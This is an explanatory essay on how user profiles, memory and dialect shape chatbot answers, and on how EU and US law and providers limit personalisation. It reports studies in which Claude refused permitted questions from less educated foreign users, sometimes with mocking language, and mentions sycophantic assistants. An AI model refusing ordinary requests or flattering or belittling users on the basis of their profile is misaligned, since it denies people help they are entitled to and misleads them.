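Answers to science questions scored 26 points lower for Iranian users who lacked schooling than for educated Americans. The drop was only about four points for Americans who lacked schooling, and there was almost none for educated Iranians.

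Some of the lost accuracy came from refusals. Across the experiments, Claude refused 10.9 per cent of questions from foreign users with little education, compared with 3.6 per cent when it had no description of the user. The researchers read its refusals to less educated users and found condescending or mocking language in 44 per cent of them. Claude declined to tell a user described as a Russian villager when ovulation usually occurs, partly because the question was unrelated to fishing or old cars.

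The other two models behaved differently. GPT-4's scores moved by less than two points in this experiment. Llama's science score fell by 21 points for the educated American but only 12 for the educated Iranian, which looks more like the profile distracting a small model from the question than prejudice. Such distraction would harm users with any kind of profile.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that many of the descriptions in the wider study were caricatures. In one, a villager says "book learning not my strong". Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot like this, but a memory system can now attach a description of them to every question.

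### Whether newer models still do it

Akpinar and colleagues ran a related test on six models, two of them from 2025. They used randomly chosen descriptions unrelated to the question and told the models to be objective. The table shows the share of correct answers on general trivia and on biomedical research questions.

| Model | Trivia, no description | Trivia, with description | Biomedical, no description | Biomedical, with description |
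|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 88% | 60% | 40% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% | 92% | 53% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89% | 88% | 49% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 93% | 45% | 42% |

The oldest Claude model, from the same generation as the one Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested, had the worst failures. In one published failure, a model told a professional swimmer that it had no relevant knowledge about who invented the hovercraft, although it could answer when it had no information about the asker. Trivia scores hardly changed for the other three models in the table, but on biomedical questions Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost nine points and the two models from 2025 lost three or four.

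The test did not use the earlier experiment's descriptions of foreign or poorly educated users, so it cannot show whether that particular bias has gone. A separate comparison of Claude models by users' reading level suggests that some of it persisted at least until Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On very hard science questions, that model scored 48.5 per cent for users whose descriptions implied basic reading skills and 53.8 per cent for those whose descriptions implied advanced skills.

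The PRISK tests, reported in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, covered later models. Adding a user profile lowered accuracy on mathematics, common sense and general knowledge by up to 4.3 per cent in three models, including GPT-5.4 mini. The published figures do not show whether some kinds of user lost more than others. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) compared the answers models gave to 100 invented people asking the same factual questions, and found average similarity scores from 0.67 to 0.91, depending on the model. These scores are a weak measure of quality, because two answers can differ and both be right.

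Large losses of accuracy now look uncommon in leading models, but small ones persist. A loss of four points would be hard for any user to notice, and she would have no reason to suspect that her profile had caused it.

### What a name changes

A first name is a much weaker clue to who is asking than a description. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a study for OpenAI, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) examined how users' names, which ChatGPT can store, affect its answers. They took the opening messages of real chats and generated answers under different user names, varying the gender or the racial group, out of four, that each name typically suggests. A language model then compared the answers.

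The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy or clarity between groups. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1 per cent of pairs of answers, after allowing for random variation. The rate was highest in story writing, where it exceeded 2 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model. For the other models, it stayed below 1 per cent on every task. Training on feedback reduced the models' bias to between a third and a twelfth of its earlier level.

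This result is reassuring about names and fits GPT-4's consistency in the earlier experiment. It is less reassuring about race, because the model that made the comparisons matched human ratings closely on gender but less closely on racial stereotypes. The method also kept the wording of every message the same, but real users differ in how they write, and those differences matter more than their names.

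### Prejudice against a dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a technique from linguistics in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in two dialects. They gave 12 models pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English, along with other tweets whose meanings differed. One pair began "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". The models then had to describe the writer, choose a job for them or decide a court case, without being told anyone's race.

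The models associated the African American English tweets with words such as "lazy" and "stupid", and matched their writers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7 per cent of the time for African American English and 62.1 per cent for standard English. When the crime was murder, they chose a death sentence over life imprisonment 27.7 per cent of the time for African American English and 22.8 per cent for standard English.

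When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used only positive words. Training on human feedback had improved their responses when the group was named, but not their responses to African American English. Larger models processed the dialect better but showed more prejudice against it.

Most of those 12 models were already old, but later work has found the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 16 of 19 models rated writers of African American English as less intelligent and 18 rated them as more toxic. Llama 4 Maverick's score for whether a writer was worth hiring fell from 0.81 to 0.54. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues found that the gap generally widened when a model rated both dialect versions together, as it might when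 ranking job applicants, though not for some Llama models.

These experiments all test how models judge people, but an assistant mostly answers people's questions. A model that rates a writer poorly could still give her the right train times. There is some evidence that dialect affects answers too. Akpinar and colleagues cite work by Kantharuban and colleagues in which racial cues, including dialect, led models to recommend stereotyped books and films.

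In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two small open-weight models to complete sentences about politics, religion, race and gender. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black. When the request was in African American English or Singaporean English instead, they almost never refused, and their answers were slightly closer to the original Wikipedia text but more negative in tone. Dialect speakers therefore got help more often, but with less protection. The only dialect cue was one invented sentence beginning with "Yo" or "Eh", so real speakers might get different results. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) makes the broader point that findings about a group can depend on how researchers signal that a user belongs to it.

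Attempts to remove the prejudice have had mixed results. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give both versions of a tweet the score it had given the standard one. This reduced the gap on several traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but worked less reliably when it compared them. Prompt instructions are even less dependable. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), asking models to reason step by step widened the gap for Llama 3.2, and giving them a role to play narrowed it only for Claude Haiku.

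### Imperfect English and small languages

People who write English as a second language may get worse answers even if the model is not biased against them. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, took real requests for writing help made in Chinese and used a model to translate them into English at different levels of skill. They gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models. Poorly organised requests tended to get poorly organised answers, though the answers did not copy spelling mistakes.

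The researchers rated each request from 1 to 4 on several aspects of its English. Each extra point was associated with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale, depending on the aspect. Moving from 1 to 4 on the aspect with the strongest association would therefore add about 0.42 points (3 × 0.14), twice the gain from a model ten times larger. That overstates the unfairness, because one of the aspects was how fully the request developed its ideas, and a human assistant would also struggle with a vague request. A model that asked a question before answering might narrow the gap, but the experiment measured only first replies.

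Some people can avoid the problem by writing in their own language. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) found no overall difference in accuracy between Persian and English for four leading models of 2025, including GPT-5. Up to a fifth of answers were right in one language and wrong in the other, although some would probably have changed on a second attempt in the same language. The engineering questions also made a difference less likely, since their formulas are identical in both versions.

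Persian has tens of millions of speakers and plenty of text online, and results for smaller languages have been much worse. When Adelani and colleagues translated standard tests into more than a dozen African languages in 2024, models scored far lower than in English or French. Translating the questions into English first helped some larger models, which suggests that they had the knowledge but could not use it when questioned in the original language. Those models are now old, and the Persian result is a reason to expect progress, but a new test is still needed to show how well models work in Chichewa.

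### The attribute exclusion rate

The PRISK tests showed that a correct answer can still leave out options that would have suited the user. The researchers also proposed the attribute exclusion rate, which measures whether a particular trait leads to such omissions. For each option, they find the share of people with the trait for whom the option was useful but missing, then subtract the corresponding share among people without the trait.

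Suppose 50 people ask how to earn extra money, and one possible answer is consulting. Twenty of them are in poor health. Consulting would suit ten of these, but the model leaves it out of its answers to eight of those ten, so the exclusion rate for people in poor health is 8/20, or 40 per cent. Consulting would suit 24 of the 30 healthy people, and the model leaves it out for six, so their exclusion rate is 6/30, or 20 per cent. The attribute exclusion rate for poor health is the difference between the two rates, 20 percentage points.

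The formula's weakness is that it divides by everyone in the group, including people the option doesn't suit. Among people whom consulting would suit, the model failed 80 per cent of the unhealthy (8/10) and 25 per cent of the healthy (6/24), a gap of 55 points. The formula can also produce a gap when the model treats everyone alike. If an option suits all of one group and half of another, and the model omits it half the time for everyone, the formula gives rates of 50 and 25 per cent. Dividing by the number of people the option suits would fix both problems.

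The published rates are hard to interpret, since the researchers list one for each invented user, all between 0.66 and 0.73, when the formula compares groups. Their clearest findings come from a simpler count of how often a model mentioned each of 42 ways to earn extra money:

- Users aged 22 or under heard more about online surveys and small digital tasks, and less about professional work.
- Women heard more about selling crafts and freelance photography, and less about better-paid careers.
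- People in poor physical health heard less about consulting and other well-paid options.

They report no such finding for income. The count covers a single question, and with 42 options per trait, about two differences would look significant by chance. It also doesn't measure whether an option was useful, so some of the gaps may be appropriate. For example, few 20-year-olds have enough experience to work as consultants. Steering women towards crafts is harder to defend, as is failing to suggest consulting to someone whose illness makes desk work one of her better choices.

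Users are unlikely to notice these omissions, because they would have to know that the missing options exist. A profile and memory together roughly halved the share of useful options in the answers, but the average usefulness rating people gave them fell only from 4.6 to 4.3 out of 5. Satisfaction surveys will therefore miss most of this problem.

### Personalisation as a repair

An unpersonalised model is not neutral either. Kirk and colleagues argue that training on a few workers' ratings already personalises a model to those workers, which they call the "tyranny of the crowdworker". Haq and Saldías cite estimates that African American English makes up at most 0.18 per cent of the documents in major training collections, and evidence that reward models tend to give it lower scores. On this view, a model that learned from each user would let people whom the default model serves poorly correct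 it.

To build the PRISM dataset, released in 2024, Kirk and other researchers recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, asked about their backgrounds and what they wanted from a chatbot, and had them rate answers from 21 models in about 8,000 live conversations. The models' ranking depended on who rated them, and some models moved several places when the researchers counted ratings from only one region. Participants chose their own topics, so part of the disagreement reflects different questions rather than different tastes. But no single ranking suited everybody, which is the main premise of the argument for personalisation.

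Personalisation can correct a mismatch in taste fairly easily, since a few dozen ratings can be enough to fit a reward model to one person. It can also help a model interpret a user's words by recording what she means by a local term. But it cannot supply missing knowledge. Storing the fact that a user speaks Chichewa does not improve the model's Chichewa, which requires more training on the language.

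An assistant can also draw the wrong conclusions from how someone speaks. It can understand a dialect without imitating it. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) compared two settings of a Gemini model. The setting that reasoned before replying used fewer features of the dialect, yet people slightly preferred its replies. If an assistant guesses a user's race from her grammar and her tastes from her race, it replaces a default that didn't account for her with a stereotype. It could instead ask which style she wants.

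### When to ignore what the system knows

An assistant should use a personal fact if a good adviser would change the answer on learning it, and otherwise ignore it. Age, pregnancy and other medicines can all change the safe dose of a drug, so an assistant that already has these details should use them to answer a question about dosage, but not one about the capital of Peru.

Instructions can enforce part of this rule. In a preliminary test by Akpinar and colleagues, an irrelevant description changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on short factual questions by 22 per cent. When they told the model to be an objective question-answering assistant, the change fell to 0.3 per cent. But the model lost nine points on biomedical questions even with the same instruction, so a provider would have to check the instruction's effect on each kind of question.

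Advice needs some tailoring, but a safer rule is to use the user's traits to add or reorder options and only rarely to remove them. Someone in poor health who asks about extra income could be shown home-based work first, with consulting still on the list. The system should also give more weight to facts the user stated than to its own guesses, because a wrong guess about her sex or schooling exposes her to a stereotype without any of the benefit of tailoring. When the system assesses someone else, such as a job applicant, it should ignore that person's dialect unless the job depends on it.

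A provider can check all this by answering a sample of real questions twice, with and without the user's profile, and asking people like the user to choose between the answers without knowing which is which. This requires one extra answer per sampled question. It would also catch omissions that satisfaction surveys miss, because the people choosing would see what the personalised answer left out.

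## Who should set the limits on personalisation

A provider that compares its answers with and without a user's profile must still decide which differences to allow. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues proposed dividing such decisions into three tiers, where a rule in a higher tier overrides anything in a lower one.

| Tier | Who decides | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: fixed limits | Lawmakers | Answers that are very likely to be illegal | No threats of violence |
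| Two: optional limits and duties | The company that supplies the model or the application | Whatever suits its values and customers | Several viewpoints on contested topics |
| Three: tailored requirements | The user | Anything the other tiers leave open | A sarcastic tone |

Suppose a bank builds a chatbot on another company's model. The chatbot inherits the limits that the model's developer built in, whether the law required them or the developer chose them. The bank can add more, such as a rule against recommending individual shares. A customer can then ask for short answers in plain language, but she cannot change the settings to get share recommendations.

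This gives the most power to the model's supplier, because the supplier's limits carry over to every product built on the model. Kirk and colleagues call this power both an opportunity and a threat. They compare it to the power of app stores, which can restrain a social network by refusing to carry it.

The framework classifies answers by their content, which works better for terrorist propaganda than for manipulation. For example, an assistant that praises a high-speed railway but omits the emissions from building it has written nothing illegal. Recent laws therefore regulate systems by their effects on people or their purpose, as well as by their output.

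### What European law fixes

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit weaknesses due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. These bans have applied since February 2025, and the European Commission announced that it began enforcing the Act in August 2026 (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

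The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains how the Commission's guidelines interpret these bans. A manipulative technique breaks the law only if it substantially distorts someone's behaviour, impairs their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The company need not have intended any of this, but the ban does not apply if the result was incidental and the company had taken suitable precautions.

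Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its significance depends partly on how severe and lasting it is and how vulnerable the affected people are. For example, a therapeutic chatbot that gets people with cognitive disabilities to buy expensive medical products is a violation. A music service that detects a listener's mood and picks songs to match is acceptable if it avoids playing too many depressing songs.

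Personalisation makes it harder to apply EU consumer law's usual test, which is how a practice would affect an average consumer. A message written for one anxious person may not affect the average consumer. The Future of Privacy Forum notes this difficulty. An authority would have to judge the effect on that person, which would require obtaining her conversations.

The AI Act also places duties on developers of the most advanced models, who can meet them by following a code of practice. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter describe the code as voluntary. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers that follow it must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. They reduce each risk until they judge it acceptable. Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments are an example of what such an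 assessment might involve, but companies still largely assess their own models.

The newest prohibition took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that produce realistic sexual or intimate material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Under the conditions quoted by Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, a provider breaks the ban if its system exists to produce such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A user breaks the ban only by using a system to produce such material.

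Large companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms the limit is the lower of the two, so the maker of a "nudification" app with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €70,000. If its sales are growing quickly, an order to withdraw the app would hurt the firm more than the fine.

### Data protection and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

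Older privacy laws can apply to an assistant's memory. Loomba and Leong (2026) point out in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that an assistant's saved facts typically sit in searchable storage, much like a customer database. Companies may therefore have to let people see, correct and delete these facts, which would be far harder if the information were in a model's weights. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. California's privacy law treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information, so an assistant's guesses about a user can be protected as much as what the user told it.

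The GDPR also lets people refuse profiling for direct marketing, and Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A chatbot's advice usually isn't a decision about its user, so Article 22 will rarely apply to it. A separate, stricter EU law on political advertising, in effect since October 2025, allows targeting with personal data only if people have given explicit consent for that purpose, and prohibits profiling based on sensitive data such as religion.

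In November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes several provisions that bear on personalisation:

- No trader could design or run an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers.
- No trader could use profiling to aim adverts at people it knows with reasonable certainty to be minors, or use sensitive data to target adverts at anyone.
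- Personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm would be illegal where the trader knows that the customer is a minor or vulnerable.
- The Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover for some large cross-border violations.

The general ban on manipulation doesn't require significant harm, so it could cover cases that Article 5 of the AI Act misses. But it applies to interfaces, and a court may have to decide whether a chatbot's interface includes its answers as well as its buttons.

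Traders would not have to collect extra data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable. This protects privacy, but it also gives traders an incentive not to find out. A company whose assistant has memory would find it harder to claim ignorance if the assistant's records mention a user's school exams or unpaid debts.

The proposal has critics on both sides. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the article on advertising leaves out a broader ban the Commission had considered, on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) welcomes the new prohibitions but argues that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026), written for the technology industry association CCIA, objects that the proposal duplicates laws already in force. *Assessing the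 EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal protects people well enough from AI agents and personalised prices. Parliament and the member states can still change all of it, and the rules would apply only a year after becoming law.

### Companion chatbots in American states

American states have concentrated on companion chatbots and children. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to say that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it human, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and must take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. Anyone harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York has a similar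 but shorter law.

California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to sustain a relationship over several conversations. A general assistant with memory could therefore fall under the law even if its maker never sold it as a friend. But the law doesn't limit what the system may remember, and its reminders to take a break don't address bad advice the system has already given.

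States can also use ordinary consumer law. Utah sued Snap in 2025, partly over its My AI chatbot, and Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 over harm to children. Such cases can force companies to hand over internal records, but they are slow, and a settlement may leave the legal question unanswered.

### What providers choose and users control

Providers' own rules often go further than the law, but they differ from one company to another. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 prohibited political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic relaxed its restrictions on political content the same year but continued to forbid deception and voter targeting. A campaign that one company turns away may therefore find another that accepts it, or it can use an open-weight model.

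Rules for minors also vary. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. OpenAI introduced parental controls that let parents switch off memory. These measures depend on knowing a user's age. To guess age from conversations, a company has to profile every user, and asking for identity documents means collecting even more sensitive data.

Some providers limit what memory may be used for. But OpenAI expanded the targeting available to advertisers without asking its users, and it can likewise relax its limits on saving sensitive details and on showing adverts in health conversations.

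ChatGPT users can correct its memories, refuse personalised adverts, switch memory off or start a temporary chat that does not use it. These controls are useful, but the Future of Privacy Forum warns that deletion may cover only some kinds of data and becomes difficult once a company has used the data for training.

A memory system can also recreate a fact that a user has deleted. If she removes an entry about her pregnancy but keeps a dozen chats about prenatal vitamins, a system that reads those chats may infer the pregnancy again. A record that she doesn't want the subject stored would prevent this, but that record would itself have to name the subject.

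### Four cases

The table shows how each tier deals with four of the problems that personalisation and cheap adaptation create.

| Case | Law | Provider | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden sponsor | Consumer law probably catches it, but proof is difficult | Can separate advice from sales | Rarely notices |
| A flattering assistant | Misses most of it | Can test for it and change the model | May like it |
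| An adapter that copies a classmate's face | Covers some of the people involved | Hosting sites can remove the file | The victim has no controls |
| A scam run on a downloaded model | Already a crime, but enforcement is difficult | Has no control after release | The victim is not the user |

If a chatbot recommends a seven-dollar book in return for a hidden payment, the harm to the buyer is unlikely to count as significant under the AI Act. But EU consumer law already bans search results that conceal payment for a higher ranking, however small the buyer's loss, and a chatbot's list of products seems similar enough for the rule to apply. Violations are hard to detect because users rarely notice the steering and an investigator would need access to the company's records.

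A company's promise that adverts don't affect its answers is more useful than CIPPIC, the Canadian clinic, suggested when it called OpenAI's assurance a marketing pitch. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has long treated broken public promises as deceptive, so a company that breaks this one takes a legal risk. But openly labelled sponsorship could satisfy disclosure rules and still steer people almost as well as unlabelled sponsorship, because labels had little effect in the experiment.

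The law mostly does not cover an assistant that flatters its users. The flattery may be unintended, and one bad answer about a quarrel rarely causes harm that an authority could measure or trace. Article 5 might apply if the assistant encouraged someone to stop taking a necessary medicine, but the authority would still have to show that the assistant used a manipulative technique rather than made an ordinary mistake. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that false information caused by a model's errors is not a prohibited practice if the provider has warned users about such errors.

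That leaves the provider, which can measure sycophancy across thousands of conversations and withdraw a bad update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. It can also store corrections along with users' beliefs. But its incentives are mixed, because people may return more often to an assistant that agrees with them. If providers had to publish results from a standard sycophancy test, with memory on and off, outsiders could check whether they were limiting sycophancy, and regulators would not need a new definition of manipulation.

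The nudification ban treats the people involved in the adapter case differently. Suppose a pupil downloads an open image model, trains an adapter on 20 photographs of a classmate and makes sexual pictures of her. The AI Act exempts people from users' duties when they act for purely personal, non-professional reasons, but it is uncertain whether this exemption would protect the pupil. Criminal law may apply to him anyway. If he uploads the adapter, a court might have to decide whether a small file that does nothing without its base model counts as an AI system.

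The ban applies to the developer of a base model not meant for sexual fakes only if the model can produce them without "significant technical modification". Training an adapter may take 15 minutes on a consumer computer, so a regulator could reasonably decide that this is not significant. Developers would then need safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and none has proved reliable against determined attackers. If the regulator decides that it is significant, abusers can still use adapters to get round the safeguards that the law requires. The ban more clearly covers a system that undresses someone from a single photograph, because such a system needs no adapter.

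The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, says corrective measures should take account of how a developer released its system, including open-source releases. This is realistic, but it gives developers little reason to choose a release method that lets them correct mistakes.

Fraud committed with a downloaded model is illegal at every step. The Commission's guidelines list an AI system that targets older people with personalised scams as an example of prohibited exploitation. A gang that ignores fraud law will also ignore the AI Act, and it can remove the model's refusals. Payment checks and limits on new accounts offer more protection.

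In both cases, the abuser has the controls. Kirk and colleagues mention harm to other people, but their third tier gives choices only to users. People who never use the system depend on the law, hosting sites and services such as banks for protection. They need a quick way to demand that a likeness be removed or a payment frozen, without opening an account with the model's developer.

### Who decides what counts as harmful influence

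The threshold of significant harm leaves a lot of manipulation legal, and there is a good argument for that. Charities, preachers and political campaigners all appeal to emotion, and philosophers disagree about whether an open guilt trip is manipulation. An official with the power to punish every influence that weakens someone's reasoning would therefore have wide discretion, and might use it against critics of the government. Requiring evidence of significant harm limits that discretion.

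The argument for a lower threshold is that small harms add up. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission estimates that its Digital Fairness package could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including wasted time. That is around €30 for each of the EU's about 450 million people. Few people would sue over €30, and one person's loss would probably not count as significant.

Akbulut and colleagues add a practical reason to look at techniques as well as results. An unreleased model hasn't harmed any customers, so testers must rely mainly on its behaviour.

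A sensible compromise would ban a short list of practices outright, such as secret payment, and keep the significant-harm test for influence that is harder to classify. The Digital Fairness Act takes a similar approach, with a list of deceptive designs that are always illegal. The Commission could extend this list itself, which would help it keep up with new tricks but give unelected officials more say over what counts as manipulative. Publishing the evidence and allowing appeals would reduce that worry.

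Providers shouldn't set the limits on personalisation alone, since they profit from some of the influence those limits would restrict. But they hold the records of users' conversations, and regulators without access to those records would be guessing. Regulators would also need tests on people in their own countries.

### Whose values set the bounds

Kirk and colleagues would let a model express different political views, but only within liberal democratic values, a limit that excludes fascism. Someone from another political tradition might fairly call this a political choice. If an American company applies this limit to a widely used model, developers who use the model in Nairobi or Jakarta inherit it.

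A model without limits on personalisation still wouldn't be neutral, because its training favours the tastes of the people who rated its answers. A model that adapts fully to its user can also reinforce the views of someone who is becoming violent. Kirk and colleagues worry that this would deepen divisions. The people threatened by such a user have a stake in the limits, however sincere the user's views are.

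Leaving the fixed limits to each country could also expose users to laws that violate human rights. A state that punishes homosexuality, for example, might require an assistant to condemn a gay user or report him. In the framework, national law overrides both the provider and the user, with no exception for such laws. A company can refuse to operate there, but then all its users in that country lose the service. International human rights law would be a better minimum standard than any one country's customs, though governments disagree about how to interpret it.

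Providers could avoid much of this conflict by treating questions about a user's own life differently from questions of fact and questions about what other people should do. An assistant can plan a wedding, a funeral or a diet according to her religion without imposing that religion on anybody. When she asks whether a vaccine works, her religion shouldn't change the answer. If she asks whether abortion should be legal, the assistant can explain her tradition's reasons well and also explain why others disagree.

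That last rule is itself a liberal one, since some traditions consider it harmful to air opposing arguments. It still seems right as a default for adults, because a user can't weigh reasons that the assistant leaves out, and she is free to ignore the other side's reasons if it includes them.

### Consent to inferences nobody sees

Defenders of consent point out that people willingly give up some privacy for convenience. Someone who has explained her illness to an assistant ten times may be delighted when it remembers. If every stored fact required a separate permission, she would face too many questions, and most people would click "yes" without reading. On this view, a clear explanation, a visible list of memories and an off switch are enough.

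A user who agrees to "memory" does not know what the system will infer about her. Loomba and Leong give the example of a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. The system might wrongly infer that the user is no longer allergic. She could not have agreed to that inference in advance, because the system had not yet made it.

If the system saved the mistake, a visible list would let her correct it. But a model can infer something while writing an answer and never store it. It might guess from her spelling that she left school early and simplify its advice. Rights to see and delete data are of little use here, because the only trace is an answer that may look normal.

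Memories can also contain information about other people. A woman who asks for advice about her brother's drinking may consent to having her own worries stored, but she can't consent for him. He has no account and probably doesn't know the record exists.

Consent therefore works better when a user can judge the result and easily change her mind, as she can with shorter answers. She can't tell whether a guess about her health affected an advert or a price, so rules on what a company may do with such information protect her better than another consent form. The proposed ban on using sensitive data to target adverts is an example.

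Assistants could also disclose important inferences when they use them. For example, an assistant that recommends a cheaper treatment because it has inferred that the user has money problems could briefly say so, which would let the user correct a mistake. It would not need to explain every choice of word. A model's explanation of its advice may be wrong, so providers should check these disclosures by changing the stored information and seeing whether the advice changes.

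### Whether rules on providers can reach open weights

Kirk and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their framework assumes companies will cooperate or regulation will force them to. Anyone with enough skill and computing power could already run their own system using an open-weight model. The framework's top tier relies on the model provider to enforce the law, but a downloaded model has no provider in a position to do so.

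The AI Act applies to some open models. Its exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't cover practices banned by Article 5, and developers of the most advanced open models must assess serious risks before release, just as developers of closed ones must. This timing is right because developers no longer control every copy after release.

But the Act identifies the most advanced models mainly by the amount of computing used to train them, with a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates this amount as six operations per weight for each token of training text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with 8 billion weights and about 15 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23, about a fourteenth of the threshold. With a good reward model choosing its replies, the same model matched a much larger commercial one at changing people's political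 opinions.

Under Commission guidance from 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training an adapter uses a tiny fraction of that, so the rule normally exempts both a hospital that adapts a model to its own notes and someone who removes a model's refusals.

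A lower threshold would cover more harmful models, but it would also cover thousands of university projects and small firms, and it would still depend on people obeying the law. Regulators would achieve more by focusing on the businesses that make adapted models easy to find and use. For example, pressure from payment companies helped lead to Civitai's ban on models of real people.

Rules on providers can therefore reach the first release, the main hosting sites and anybody who sells access to the result, but not a gang with a private copy. This is a reason to demand more testing before release for abilities that could cause great harm. Stricter rules on new releases would do very little about fraud, though, because even a small, old model is good enough for it.
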